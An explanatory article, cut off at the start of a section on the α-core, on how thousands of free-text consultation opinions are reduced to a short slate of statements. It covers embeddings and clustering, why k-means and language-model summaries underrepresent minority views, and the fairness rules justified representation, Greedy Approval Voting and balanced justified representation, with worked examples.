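# Proportional representation when free-text opinions are clustered into a few statements

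## How are thousands of written opinions reduced to a short list?

Governments and other public bodies hold public consultations to ask people for their views before making a decision. Many consultations include open questions, which people answer in their own words, and there can easily be more answers than a team of officials can read. France's Grand Débat National, a nationwide consultation in 2019, drew 355,000 written contributions on taxation, public services, democracy and ecology, according to *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026). Online deliberation platforms, such as the open-source Polis and the commercial Remesh, also collect too much text to read in full. Their participants write short statements and vote on each other's. In both cases, somebody has to reduce the material to a list that decision-makers can read in a few minutes.

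Governments already use software for part of this work. The British tool Consult took about two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review by theme, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Two groups of experts who also sorted responses agreed with each other only 55% of the time, so there is no agreed grouping to check the software against. Consult has supported 38 consultations in ten departments, and the UK government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027.

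Computational social choice, the field that uses mathematics and computer science to study voting rules and other collective decisions, treats the reduction as an election. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) observed that selecting a few comments based on agreement and disagreement is the same problem as electing a committee, with the comments as candidates and the short list as the committee. Results about fair representation in parliaments and committees therefore also apply to lists of opinions.

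A participant is a person whose written opinion enters the process, and n is the number of participants. The short list is called a slate, and k is the number of statements on it. For example, a consultation with 5,000 participants and a slate of ten statements has n = 5,000 and k = 10.

### From texts to statements

The first step is often to split up contributions that hold several opinions. Lequeu and colleagues had annotators divide 1,231 contributions to the Grand Débat into 2,285 single-topic units, with as many as eleven from one contribution. Language models then rewrote each unit as a sentence that makes sense on its own, and the annotators corrected the rewrites. The rewritten units formed tighter clusters than the original ones. The silhouette score, which is higher when texts lie close to their own cluster and far from the next, rose from 0.46 to 0.59.

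Rewriting can add claims that the citizen never made. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 rewrites that annotators had needed to correct and found that 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions absent from the original text. Fine-tuning a small model on the corrected examples reduced such additions to 2% of rewrites, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1. Splitting opinions by topic also means that a person who raises four topics appears as four texts, so a system meant to represent people must record who wrote each text.

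A model then turns each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, usually several hundred. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in space that represents the text. Texts that discuss the same topic in similar words tend to have points close together.

Next, an algorithm groups the points. One common method, k-means, looks for k central points that minimize the total squared distance from each text to its nearest central point. Another method starts with every text in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters until the remaining ones are too far apart. *When Models Disagree* (2026) applies this second method to short labels for the arguments in public comments, so that "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" count as one concern. Ready-made packages combine these steps. BERTopic, for example, embeds the texts, compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions,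 clusters them and has a language model describe each cluster. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) applies it to open survey answers.

Each group needs a statement. In clustering, a center is a point that represents the points around it. K-means computes the center as an average of coordinates, which has no text attached. A system can instead choose a participant's own text as the center, so the printed opinion is one that somebody holds and anyone can trace to its source. But even the best available text may express the group's view badly, or obscure it with complaints that only its writer has.

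The alternative is to have a language model write a new statement. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, favour this option because a new statement may express common ground that no participant had put into words. But since the statement is written after participants have voted, the system must predict what each of them would think of it.

Some pipelines use a language model instead of embeddings. ThemeFinder, a Python package, prompts a model in five stages, one of which proposes themes from batches of responses. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 15,368 topic annotations from 4,322 submissions on the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act. They tied the annotations to verbatim quotations so that readers can check each one against its source. Topics must still be turned into statements to form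 a slate, because participants can't agree or disagree with a topic such as "subscription cancellation".

### What the organisers know about agreement

Judging whether a slate represents people requires knowing what they think of its statements. A participant's utility for a statement is a number for how well it expresses their view. Fish and colleagues use the term to mean how accurately and completely the statement captures the participant's whole viewpoint, not just whether they like part of the statement. The simplest kind of utility is an approval, which is 1 if the participant approves the statement and 0 if not.

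The utilities can be arranged in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, uses a star for "unknown" alongside the 1s and 0s. The number of stars depends on what the organisers collected.

When participants submit only text, as with the Grand Débat contributions and the answers that Consult sorts, every entry in the table of participants' agreement with statements is missing. The organisers know what each person wrote but not what that person thinks of anyone else's text, so they have to estimate the whole table. They can use distance between texts as a proxy for utility, assuming that a participant agrees most with the statements nearest to his or her own text, or they can ask a language model to predict the agreement.

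Polis and Remesh collect votes along with text, but the votes are sparse. Halpern and colleagues report that in a Polis discussion about ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments and voted on an average of 10.57 each, roughly 5%. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, ran a process on Remesh three times with members of the US public to write guidelines for AI assistants. Each run involved more than 1,500 people, about 5,000 written responses and nearly 100,000 votes, an average of only about twenty votes per response.

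Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, according to Grossi. Remesh predicts missing votes with a statistical model, which reportedly gets 75 to 80% of them right (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*). Grossi objects that both practices attribute attitudes to participants that they never expressed. Halpern and colleagues estimate support in the whole population instead of guessing individual votes, and they use earlier votes to decide which comments to show the next participants.

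Text with ratings is the richest input. Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about abortion policy and to rate statements on a scale, and condensed their views into a slate of five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate. Unlike votes for or against, ratings distinguish a statement that a participant finds acceptable from one that expresses the participant's position exactly. Ratings can also be converted into approvals by setting a cut-off. With a stricter cut-off, fewer people approve any given statement, so a group that was large enough for a place on the slate may no longer be.

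### How many people earn a place

The quota is the size a group must reach to earn one statement on the slate. Two versions are in use, and both come from parliamentary elections. The Hare quota is n/k, the number of participants divided by the number of statements. With 5,000 participants and ten statements, it is 500, so ten separate groups of 500 would include every participant.

Under the Droop quota, a group needs more than n/(k+1) members to qualify for a place. With 5,000 participants and ten places, n/(k+1) is about 454.5, so the smallest sufficient group has 455 members. Eleven separate groups of 455 would need 5,005 people, five more than took part, so at most ten such groups can exist and ten places are enough for them. Eleven groups of 454 would need only 4,994 people, so all eleven could exist at once and one would be left without a place. The Droop quota is therefore the lowest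 threshold at which separate groups can never outnumber the places.

A group of 480 like-minded people has a claim under the Droop quota but not under the Hare quota, so a guarantee based on Droop is stronger. Halpern and colleagues and Fish and colleagues both use the Hare quota, n/k. Under either quota, a longer slate gives smaller groups a claim. If the organisers print twenty statements instead of ten, the Hare quota falls from 500 people to 250.

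### From similarity to distance

Software for comparing embeddings usually reports cosine similarity. For two embeddings x and y, this is their inner product (multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the cosine similarity s equal to the inner product x·y.

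Theorems about clustering mostly concern distances, so a conversion is necessary. The squared straight-line (Euclidean) distance between x and y expands to

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(x·y).

Both lengths are 1, so the right-hand side is 2 − 2s and the distance is √(2 − 2s).

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) compares a participant's opinion, that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics, with two rewritten versions. The version that reversed the position but kept most of the words had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while the version that kept the position but changed the words scored 0.82. The corresponding distances are 0.51 (√0.26) and 0.60 (√0.36). The embedding therefore places the participant closer to an opponent than to an ally, because shared wording raises similarity more than shared opinion does.

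A metric space is a set of points with a distance that obeys three rules. The distance from a point to itself is zero, and every other distance is positive. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. The third rule, the triangle inequality, is that the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Proofs about clustering rely heavily on this rule. For example, it implies that two participants who are both close to the same statement cannot be very far from each other.

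Many programs measure distance as 1 − s and call it "cosine distance". *When Models Disagree* uses this measure with a cut-off of 0.4. But 1 − s is half the squared Euclidean distance, and it violates the triangle inequality. For example, three embeddings of length 1 can lie in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Neighbouring embeddings have a similarity of 0.5, so 1 − s is 0.5 for each neighbouring pair. The outer two have a similarity of −0.5, so 1 − s is 1.5 for them, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. Euclidean distances satisfy the inequality, since they are 1 for each neighbouring pair and 1.73 for the outer two, which is less than 2.

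Euclidean distance and 1 − s rank the statements in the same order, so either can be used to find the nearest one. The choice matters when a theorem compares distances by a factor, as fair clustering results do when they guarantee that no large group could find a center closer by a given factor. In the example from Blair and colleagues, the agreeing text is 1.18 times as far away as the reversed one by Euclidean distance and 1.38 times as far by 1 − s. The second ratio is the square of the first, before rounding. A guarantee proved for metric distances therefore does not hold for 1 − s with the same factor, and anyone relying on it should first convert the similarities to metric distances.

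### What counts as a guarantee

In this field, a guarantee is a property that a method's slates have for any set of participants, any slate size and any pattern of opinions. A guarantee requires a proof, and a single counterexample refutes it. Experimental results cannot establish a guarantee. In the abortion survey by Fish and colleagues, 84 of the 100 people in the second sample said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That result is encouraging, but it concerns one topic in one country and does not rule out a bad slate on another topic.

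Every guarantee also assumes that the utilities or distances given to the method are right. Fish and colleagues first prove what their process achieves if a language model predicts utilities without error and always finds the best statement for a group, then test how well a real model does both. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the proofs to models that make errors. The assumption is hardest to meet when the method has only text to work from, because every utility is then an estimate. A slate can satisfy a theorem on the computed distances and still leave out 500 people whose opinions the embedding put in the wrong place.

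## Why do ordinary clustering and summarising lose minority views?

K-means chooses centers to minimize the sum of squared distances from participants to their nearest centers. K-medians, another standard method, minimizes the sum of the unsquared distances. Neither method accounts for how many people have to share a center, so a large group can get a poor one if that lowers the total. Such methods still dominate in practice, which *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) attributes to their simplicity, ability to handle large datasets and long record of usefulness.

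### Twelve people and three centers

Suppose twelve participants hold positions on a line, with four at 0, four at 1, two at 20 and two at 24. The slate has three places, so the Hare quota is 12/3 = 4 people. With four positions and three centers, two positions must share a center.

If the people at 0 and 1 share a center, k-means puts it at their average, 0.5. Each of these eight people is then 0.5 away, so the squared error is 8 × 0.5² = 2. If instead the people at 20 and 24 share a center, it is at 22. Each of these four people is then 2 away, so the squared error is 4 × 2² = 16.

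| Centers | People per center | Sum of squared distances (k-means) | Sum of distances (k-medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 20 and 24 | 8, 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 1 and 22 | 4, 4 and 4 | 16 | 8 |

Both methods select the first row, although the second gives every quota of four its own center. In the first row, eight people share one center and the other four get two. The two people at 24 get a center at their exact position with only half a quota, while the four at 1 fill a quota but have to share a center. The result is the same if every center must be a participant's own text, because the squared error is then 4 for the first row and 32 for the second.

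Squaring the distances makes a group's size matter less than its distance from other groups. Merging two groups of m people each, a distance d apart, adds 2m × (d/2)² = md²/2 to the sum of squared distances. Doubling the number of people doubles this amount, while doubling the distance quadruples it. Merging 31 people at 0 with 31 at 1 would add 15.5, still less than the 16 added by merging the last two pairs. The quota would now be 22, yet 62 people would share one center while four people kept two. K-medians is less extreme and separates the groups at 0 and 1 once each has more than eight members.

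Real programs do not always find the lowest total. The usual algorithm, Lloyd's, starts from k provisional centers, assigns everyone to the nearest, moves each center to the average of its people and repeats until nothing changes. If it started from 0, 1 and 20, it would stop at 0, 1 and 22 and, by luck, give every quota a center. But k-means++, a popular way to pick the starting points, is more likely to pick people who are far from the points already picked. In this example it leads to the lopsided result about 89% of the time.

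That result would be sensible if distance measured how badly a statement represents someone, since the people at 0 and 1 are only half a unit from their center, and a center at 22 would leave four others two units away. But distance between texts is a poor measure of this, because a short distance can separate opposite opinions. The result also gives people more representation for being far from everybody else, while seats in a proportional parliament depend on how many people vote for each party.

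*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with public parks. A city has two dense neighbourhoods close together and a sprawling suburb far away, each with a third of the residents. Placing three parks to minimize the total distance from residents to their nearest park puts two in the suburb and leaves the dense neighbourhoods to share the third.

They also show that the conflict has no upper limit. In another example, six people choose three centers. Two pairs stand at neighbouring positions, and two loners are extremely far from everyone, including each other. The quota is two, so each pair is entitled to a center, but giving each pair one leaves a loner extremely far from any center. Minimizing the total distance therefore gives each loner a center and makes the two pairs share the third.

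How often this happens depends on the data. Chen and colleagues ran k-means++ on three datasets. On measurements of iris flowers, it never left a quota-sized group whose members would all have been closer to some other center. On the records of 768 diabetes patients, it sometimes did. On network traffic data, such a group could get closer by a factor 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than under an algorithm designed for proportionality, probably because of extreme outliers. *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) studied clusters without centers, where people care who else is in their cluster. Its experiments on real data also suggest that traditional algorithms are highly unfair.

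### How Polis builds opinion groups

Polis groups people by their votes instead of their texts, but it also relies on k-means. According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the software records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass. It drops participants who voted on fewer than seven statements and fills in the others' missing votes with averages.

Polis then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to turn this table into a two-dimensional map. PCA finds the plane with the smallest total squared distance to the participants. Because the filled-in votes are averages, people who voted on few statements would end up near the middle of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that participant p voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice their original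 distance from the middle.

Polis runs k-means on this map in two stages. It first forms 100 small clusters, mainly so that the display has less data to load. It then sorts these into two, three, four and five groups and selects the number with the best silhouette score. Polis switches to a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row, so that the display doesn't keep changing.

Grossi objects that this kind of clustering can put people in a group whose center is far from their own position. He also points out that PCA was not designed for votes that are simply for or against. Like k-means, PCA minimizes a sum of squared distances, so it has a similar weakness. If a minority differs from everyone else on only a few statements, the two-dimensional map may not show the difference, and k-means cannot then recover it. *Opinion Groups*, by Polis's developers at the Computational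 Democracy Project, describes k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, but very limited in the patterns it can find compared with newer techniques.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. Of the 114 with a reported number of groups, 85 had two groups and only three had five, the maximum. A view held by a tenth of participants would get one statement on a proportional slate of ten, but on a map with two groups it will usually be merged into one of them.

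The number of groups also depends on the order in which people vote, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, he got the same number in 70, a higher one in 33 and a lower one in nine. He does not claim that his numbers are better. Polis's exported data leave out the intermediate results, so he could not reproduce the reported groups, and he advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes.

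Minority statements may also collect fewer votes, because Polis is more likely to show people a statement if earlier voters agreed with it. Gelauff calculates that a statement all ten voters supported has 121 times the priority of one all ten opposed, other things being equal. The priority formula also favours statements that divide participants, which partly offsets this effect. Because of a bug, Polis ignored these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026.

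### Summaries by language models

Language models can summarize opinions without clustering. No formula then determines which opinions they favour, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank to do this. They asked ten questions, on topics such as tipping, tariffs and refugee policy, each to a different group of 300 US residents, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one of the questions, rated a summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with another. The criteria were how well a summary represented their perspective and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers it was.

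Zhu and colleagues used 3,600 of these 4,500 annotations to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. On the other 900, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for the best general-purpose language model was about 0.20.

The researchers then had DeliberationJudge score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and eight sizes of Qwen3. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not cover the newest models. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rose as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100 opinions.

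To measure how well summaries cover minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries were less representative of those who said yes than of the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

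They also used embeddings to search for unusual opinions. After sorting the texts by stance or topic, they compared how crowded the embedding space was around each text and around its 20 nearest neighbours. They counted the most isolated tenth as minority opinions. The average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they repeated the analysis on all ten original questions, the gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of only about 0.001.

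These gaps are consistent but modest. One point on the five-point rating scale corresponds to 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so even the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point. Some of the difference may come from DeliberationJudge, which could underrate how well a summary covers opinions that were rare in its training data.

The two measures also identified mostly different people, overlapping by less than 10%. One participant who felt in the minority had only written that it was too early to judge the tariffs, which was a common view. Another, who did not feel in the minority, wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race, which the algorithm flagged as unusual. Neither measure is designed to find a quota-sized group that shares a view, and the embedding method would tend to miss one because its members have many close neighbours. The experiment is therefore evidence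 that summaries neglect unusual opinions, but it does not show how often they omit a group large enough to be entitled to a place on a slate.

### Quotas for known groups

In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) studied eight algorithms that summarise a collection of tweets by selecting some of them, and compared each group's share of the summary with its share of the collection. In 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, 7% favoured neither side, so a proportional summary of 50 tweets would include three or four of them. One algorithm selected none and two others selected only one. Women wrote 56% of the tweets in a #MeToo collection, but their share of the summary ranged from 40% to 68% depending on the algorithm. An earlier approach to such imbalances was to fix quotas for groups that the organisers already know.

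Dash and colleagues developed algorithms that select good tweets while guaranteeing each group a share of the summary, either equal or proportional to its share of the collection. A looser option, taken from US employment policy, requires the fraction of each group's tweets that enters the summary to be at least 80% of the fraction for the most favoured group.

Such quotas require organisers to know in advance which groups matter and who belongs to them, but people who answer an open consultation may not have given their gender or party. Demographic quotas also don't guarantee a place to any particular opinion. Dash and colleagues found that most of the women's tweets supported the #MeToo movement, so an algorithm could fill the women's quota entirely with supportive tweets and leave out women who had doubts. The opponents of a new road may include men and women of every party, and quotas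 by gender or party could still leave out their view.

Methods for free text therefore usually look for groups in the opinions themselves. He and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Michael Dummett, who argued in 1984 that an elected committee should reflect the ballots people cast. Groups then consist of voters with similar preferences, whoever they are. Chen and colleagues add that a rule covering every large enough group can protect a racial minority as a group even if nobody recorded race, but only if its members are close together in the data. The rule also has to cover a vast number of possible groups, since even twelve people can form 495 groups of four.

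## When does a group have a justified claim to a place on the list?

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed justified representation (JR), a rule that protects every large enough group in elections where voters approve as many candidates as they like. Several stronger rules build on JR.

JR rules out one situation: a large enough group agrees on some statement, yet none of its members approves anything on the slate. To state this exactly, let Aᵢ be the set of statements that participant i approves, and let W be the slate of k statements. W satisfies JR if there is no group S of participants for which all of the following hold:

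- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group fills a quota;
- at least one statement belongs to Aᵢ for every i in S, so the group is cohesive;
- Aᵢ ∩ W is empty for every i in S, so nobody in the group approves anything on the slate.

The size condition is the Hare quota. The cohesion condition is needed because one place can serve a group only if its members agree on something. If 500 people dislike a plan for 500 different reasons, no single statement would satisfy them all.

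Cohesion depends on which statements are available. If all participants approve only their own text, no two people form a cohesive group, and any slate satisfies JR as long as the quota is above one. People who agree with each other therefore have no claim until a person or a language model writes down what they agree on.

### Why one satisfied member is enough

A group loses its claim under JR as soon as one member approves something on the slate. The rule also applies to every quota-sized part of a larger group, which makes it stronger than it first appears. Suppose there are 5,000 participants and ten places, so the quota is 500, and 2,000 people approve the same statement. If 500 of them approved nothing on the slate, those 500 would have a valid claim. JR therefore guarantees that more than 1,500 of the 2,000 approve something on the slate.

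The same reasoning makes JR easy to check without going through every possible group. For each statement, a program counts the people who approve it but approve nothing on the slate. As Aziz and colleagues point out, the slate violates JR exactly when at least one of these counts reaches n/k.

Requiring every member of a quota-sized cohesive group to approve something on the slate would be more satisfying, but that requirement can be impossible to meet. Aziz and colleagues give an example with nine voters, three places and four candidates. Each candidate has exactly three approvers, which is a full quota, and at least one of the three approves nobody else, so satisfying every member would take all four candidates. Any three of the candidates satisfy JR, because they leave at most two voters without a candidate they approve, which is fewer than a quota.

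### Why the most approved statements can fail

The obvious way to fill a slate is to take the k statements with the most approvals. In the following made-up consultation, nine residents consider proposals for a shopping street. The slate has three places, so the quota is three people.

| Participants | A: close it to cars | B: widen the pavements | C: add bicycle lanes | D: keep disabled parking | E: cut shop rents |
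|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total approvals | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The three most approved statements are A, B and C. All their approvals come from the same five people, whose choices fill all three places. Participants 6, 7 and 8 all approve D but none of A, B and C, so a slate of those three statements violates JR.

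The minority can be much larger than a third. If 51% of voters approve the same k candidates and the other 49% approve k different ones, selecting the k most approved candidates gives the 51% every seat. Aziz and colleagues show that this rule can violate JR for every committee size of three or more.

This also happens with real opinions. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, which participants wrote on Remesh in answer to ten questions. They selected the eight most approved comments for each question, and these satisfied JR for only three of the ten questions. Most of the approvals were Remesh's predictions, so the exact number depends on how accurate they were.

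### Greedy Approval Voting

A small change to the counting solves the problem. Greedy Approval Voting (GAV) ignores people who already approve something on the slate. Call these people covered. The method works as follows:

1. For each statement, count its approvers who are not yet covered.
2. Add the statement with the highest count to the slate.
3. Mark all its approvers as covered and return to step 1, until the slate has k statements.

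If no uncovered person approves any remaining statement, the organisers can fill the other places as they like.

In the shopping street example, A wins the first round with five approvals and covers participants 1 to 5. B and C now have no uncovered approvers, although each had four at the start. D has three and E has two, so D wins the second round. Only participant 9 is still uncovered, and E takes the last place. Each of the nine participants approves at least one statement in the final slate of A, D and E.

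GAV does not always cover everyone, but it always satisfies JR. The proof by Aziz and colleagues assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Suppose that GAV has finished and that a group of at least n/k people, who all approve some statement c, is still uncovered. Then:

- The group was uncovered in every round, so c always had at least n/k uncovered approvers.
- GAV never selected c, because that would have covered the group. In each round it must have selected a statement with at least as many uncovered approvers as c.
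- Each round therefore covered at least n/k new people, and k rounds covered at least k × n/k = n.

That is everyone, so no one is left to form such a group. With 5,000 participants and ten places, for example, each of the ten rounds would have covered at least 500 new people.

The argument also works for the Droop quota. If a group of more than n/(k+1) people were left over, each round would have covered more than n/(k+1) people. After k rounds, fewer than n/(k+1) people would remain, too few to form the group.

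The proof relies on removing covered people from the count completely. Reweighted Approval Voting instead keeps counting them at a lower weight. Their weight is one half once the slate has one statement they approve, one third once it has two, and so on. This method can violate JR, although it seems fairer to large groups. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, 1,199 voters elect ten candidates, so the quota is 119.9. One candidate has 120 supporters who approve nobody else. The method first elects three broadly popular candidates, whose supporters then still count for half. With those half votes, seven other candidates have 120.5 points each and take the remaining seats, so the 120 voters get no representative. Aziz and colleagues prove that any fixed positive weight for people who already have one representative leads to such failures on long enough slates.

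### Places that JR leaves open

JR often determines only a few of the places. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that on a slate of seven, two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy it. Suppose that 700 people take part, 350 of them approve one statement and another 320 approve a second. Only 30 people approve neither, far below the quota of 100. The other five places could go to five rewordings of the first statement, or to statements that nobody approves, and the slate would still satisfy JR.

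Revel and colleagues found the same in the campus protest comments, where one or two were enough to satisfy JR for each of the ten questions, leaving at least six of the eight places open.

Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, explain part of this mathematically. They assume that each voter approves each candidate independently with probability p. The chance that a voter approves a particular candidate but none of s others is then p(1 − p)ˢ. If this is below 1/k and there are many voters, almost certainly fewer than n/k of them will approve that candidate but none of the s others, so the s candidates satisfy JR on their own. For a slate of ten, any four candidates are enough, whatever the value of p. For a slate of any size, half that number is enough.

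Real opinions are not independent, so this calculation doesn't show how many places JR will leave open in a given consultation. Elkind and colleagues also describe an opposite case. The voters form k equal blocs that have no approved candidates in common, and all but one of the blocs approve only one candidate. JR then determines every place except the last. It leaves little choice when opinion splits into many separate groups of about one quota each, and much more when a few statements are popular with almost everybody.

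Open places can be useful because organisers can fill them according to some other goal. Revel and colleagues first satisfied JR with a greedy method and then added the most approved comments. On average, 5% of participants approved nothing on the resulting slates, compared with 18% when the researchers took the eight most approved comments. But organisers could also give the open places to a tiny minority without violating JR.

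### Balanced justified representation

GAV can produce such a lopsided slate by itself. In another example by Aziz and colleagues, 100 voters fill three places. Ninety-eight of them approve both a and b, one approves only c and one approves only d. GAV first selects a or b, which covers all 98, and then selects c and d, so two voters receive two of the three places. The slate satisfies JR because it covers every voter.

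One response is to give large groups a claim to several places. Fish and colleagues instead think such slates are flawed because too many people have to share one statement, so their rule, balanced justified representation (BJR), limits how many people each statement can represent.

Under BJR there must be a way to assign every participant to one statement on the slate so that each statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down. Write ω(i) for participant i's assigned statement and uᵢ(α) for that participant's utility for a statement α. The slate satisfies BJR if, for at least one such assignment, there is no group S, statement α and threshold ϑ with

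- |S| ≥ n/k;
- uᵢ(α) ≥ ϑ for every i in S;
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < ϑ for every i in S.

The threshold lets BJR handle ratings as well as approvals. In the abortion survey by Fish and colleagues, ratings ran from 0 to 6 and the quota was 20. Twenty people would have a valid complaint if they all rated some statement 5 or higher and all rated their assigned statements below 5. If one of them rated their assigned statement 5 or higher, the complaint would fail at that threshold.

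When people either approve a statement or don't, the only threshold that matters is 1. A group then has a complaint if all its members approve the same statement but none approves the one they were assigned. Every slate that satisfies BJR also satisfies JR. If no member of a quota-sized cohesive group approves anything on the slate, no assignment can give any of them a statement they approve, so the group has a complaint under BJR.

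A slate can pass JR but fail BJR, as the example with 98 like-minded voters shows. On the slate of a, c and d, one statement gets 34 people and the others get 33 each, so at most 34 of the 98 can be assigned to a. The other 64 or more have to go to c or d, which they do not approve, although they all approve b. They exceed the quota of 33⅓, so they have a valid complaint, and no other assignment removes it.

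Replacing d with b repairs the slate. Of the 98, 34 are assigned to a, 33 to b and 31 to c. The voter who approves c and the one who approves d are also assigned to c. Only 32 people are dissatisfied, which is less than a quota. The assignment measures how much of the slate each group uses. It does not imply that all 33 people assigned to c hold that opinion.

A slate that satisfies BJR always exists. Fish and colleagues build one in k rounds with a method similar to GAV. Each round selects a statement and n/k of the remaining people so that the lowest utility any of them gets from the statement is as high as possible. The method then assigns those people to the statement and removes them, but the statement's other supporters remain for later rounds.

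If a group of at least n/k people all have utility of at least ϑ for some statement α, the whole group is still available at the start of the first round that removes one of its members. Selecting α in that round would give n/k people a utility of at least ϑ. The method selects a statement at least as good by this measure, so the member it removes gets a utility of at least ϑ, and the group has no complaint.

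Hafid and colleagues later restated BJR for approvals to require that at least one group member be assigned to the exact statement the group named. This version can be impossible to satisfy. If everyone approves the same four statements and the slate has three places, the whole population can always name one that was left out. Under the original definition, these people have no complaint because each of them approves their assigned statement.

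### Why each person gets one statement

BJR depends only on how well each participant's assigned statement represents them. Other rules add up a participant's utilities for everything on the slate, which makes sense for a parliament, where a voter may benefit from several allies. Fish and colleagues argue that adding up utilities works badly for summaries of opinion because it favours vague statements.

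Their example has two participants and two places. Each participant has a detailed statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0. Both participants rate two vague statements 2. A slate of the two vague statements gives each person a total of 4, while a slate of the two detailed ones gives each person 3, so rules that add up ratings do not choose the detailed slate. Under BJR the quota is one person, so anyone assigned to a vague statement has a justified claim to the detailed statement they rate 3, and only the detailed slate satisfies BJR.

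The detailed slate is more useful to somebody who wants to learn what the public thinks, because the vague one hides the two participants' disagreement. But this argument depends on each statement expressing a whole viewpoint. If the statements covered separate aspects of a topic, such as the cost of a road and its noise, a participant could reasonably want several of them on the slate. Fish and colleagues accept that this would also have been a legitimate choice. The distinction matters in practice because many pipelines split contributions into single-topic units, which BJR's rationale fits less well.

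### Why a group needs a common threshold

Under BJR, a statement that would make every member of a group better off does not always give the group a justified claim. Suppose a new statement would raise one member's utility from 0 to 1 and another's from 1 to 2. No single threshold is above both members' current utilities and also met by both new ones. The second member already meets a threshold of 1, and the new statement would not bring the first member up to a threshold of 2.

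It would be natural to drop the threshold and let a quota-sized group complain whenever some statement is better for all its members. Fish and colleagues show that no slate may then be free of complaints. In their example, six people fill three places, so the quota is two. The first three people have these utilities:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
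| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The other three people have the same pattern of utilities for three statements of their own, and neither trio gets any utility from the other's statements. The slate has only three places, so at least one trio has at most one of its statements on it.

Suppose this trio is the one in the table and its statement is α. Person 2 then has a utility of at most 1 and person 3 has 0. Both would be better off with β, which gives them 2 and 1, and two people are a full quota. But if β replaces α, persons 3 and 1 would both prefer γ, and if γ then replaces β, persons 1 and 2 would both prefer α, so the process never ends.

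BJR avoids the cycle because it does not count these complaints. The slate can include α for the first trio and two statements for the other trio, with persons 1 and 2 assigned to α. Persons 2 and 3 would both still gain from β, but under BJR they have no claim to it.

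## How does proportionally fair clustering work, and how close to fair can it get?

BJR avoids endless replacements by disregarding some complaints in which every member of a group would gain. Proportionally fair clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the same problem by counting a complaint only if every member would gain by more than a fixed factor. It needs only a distance between each participant and each possible statement, not approvals or ratings.

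### The α-core

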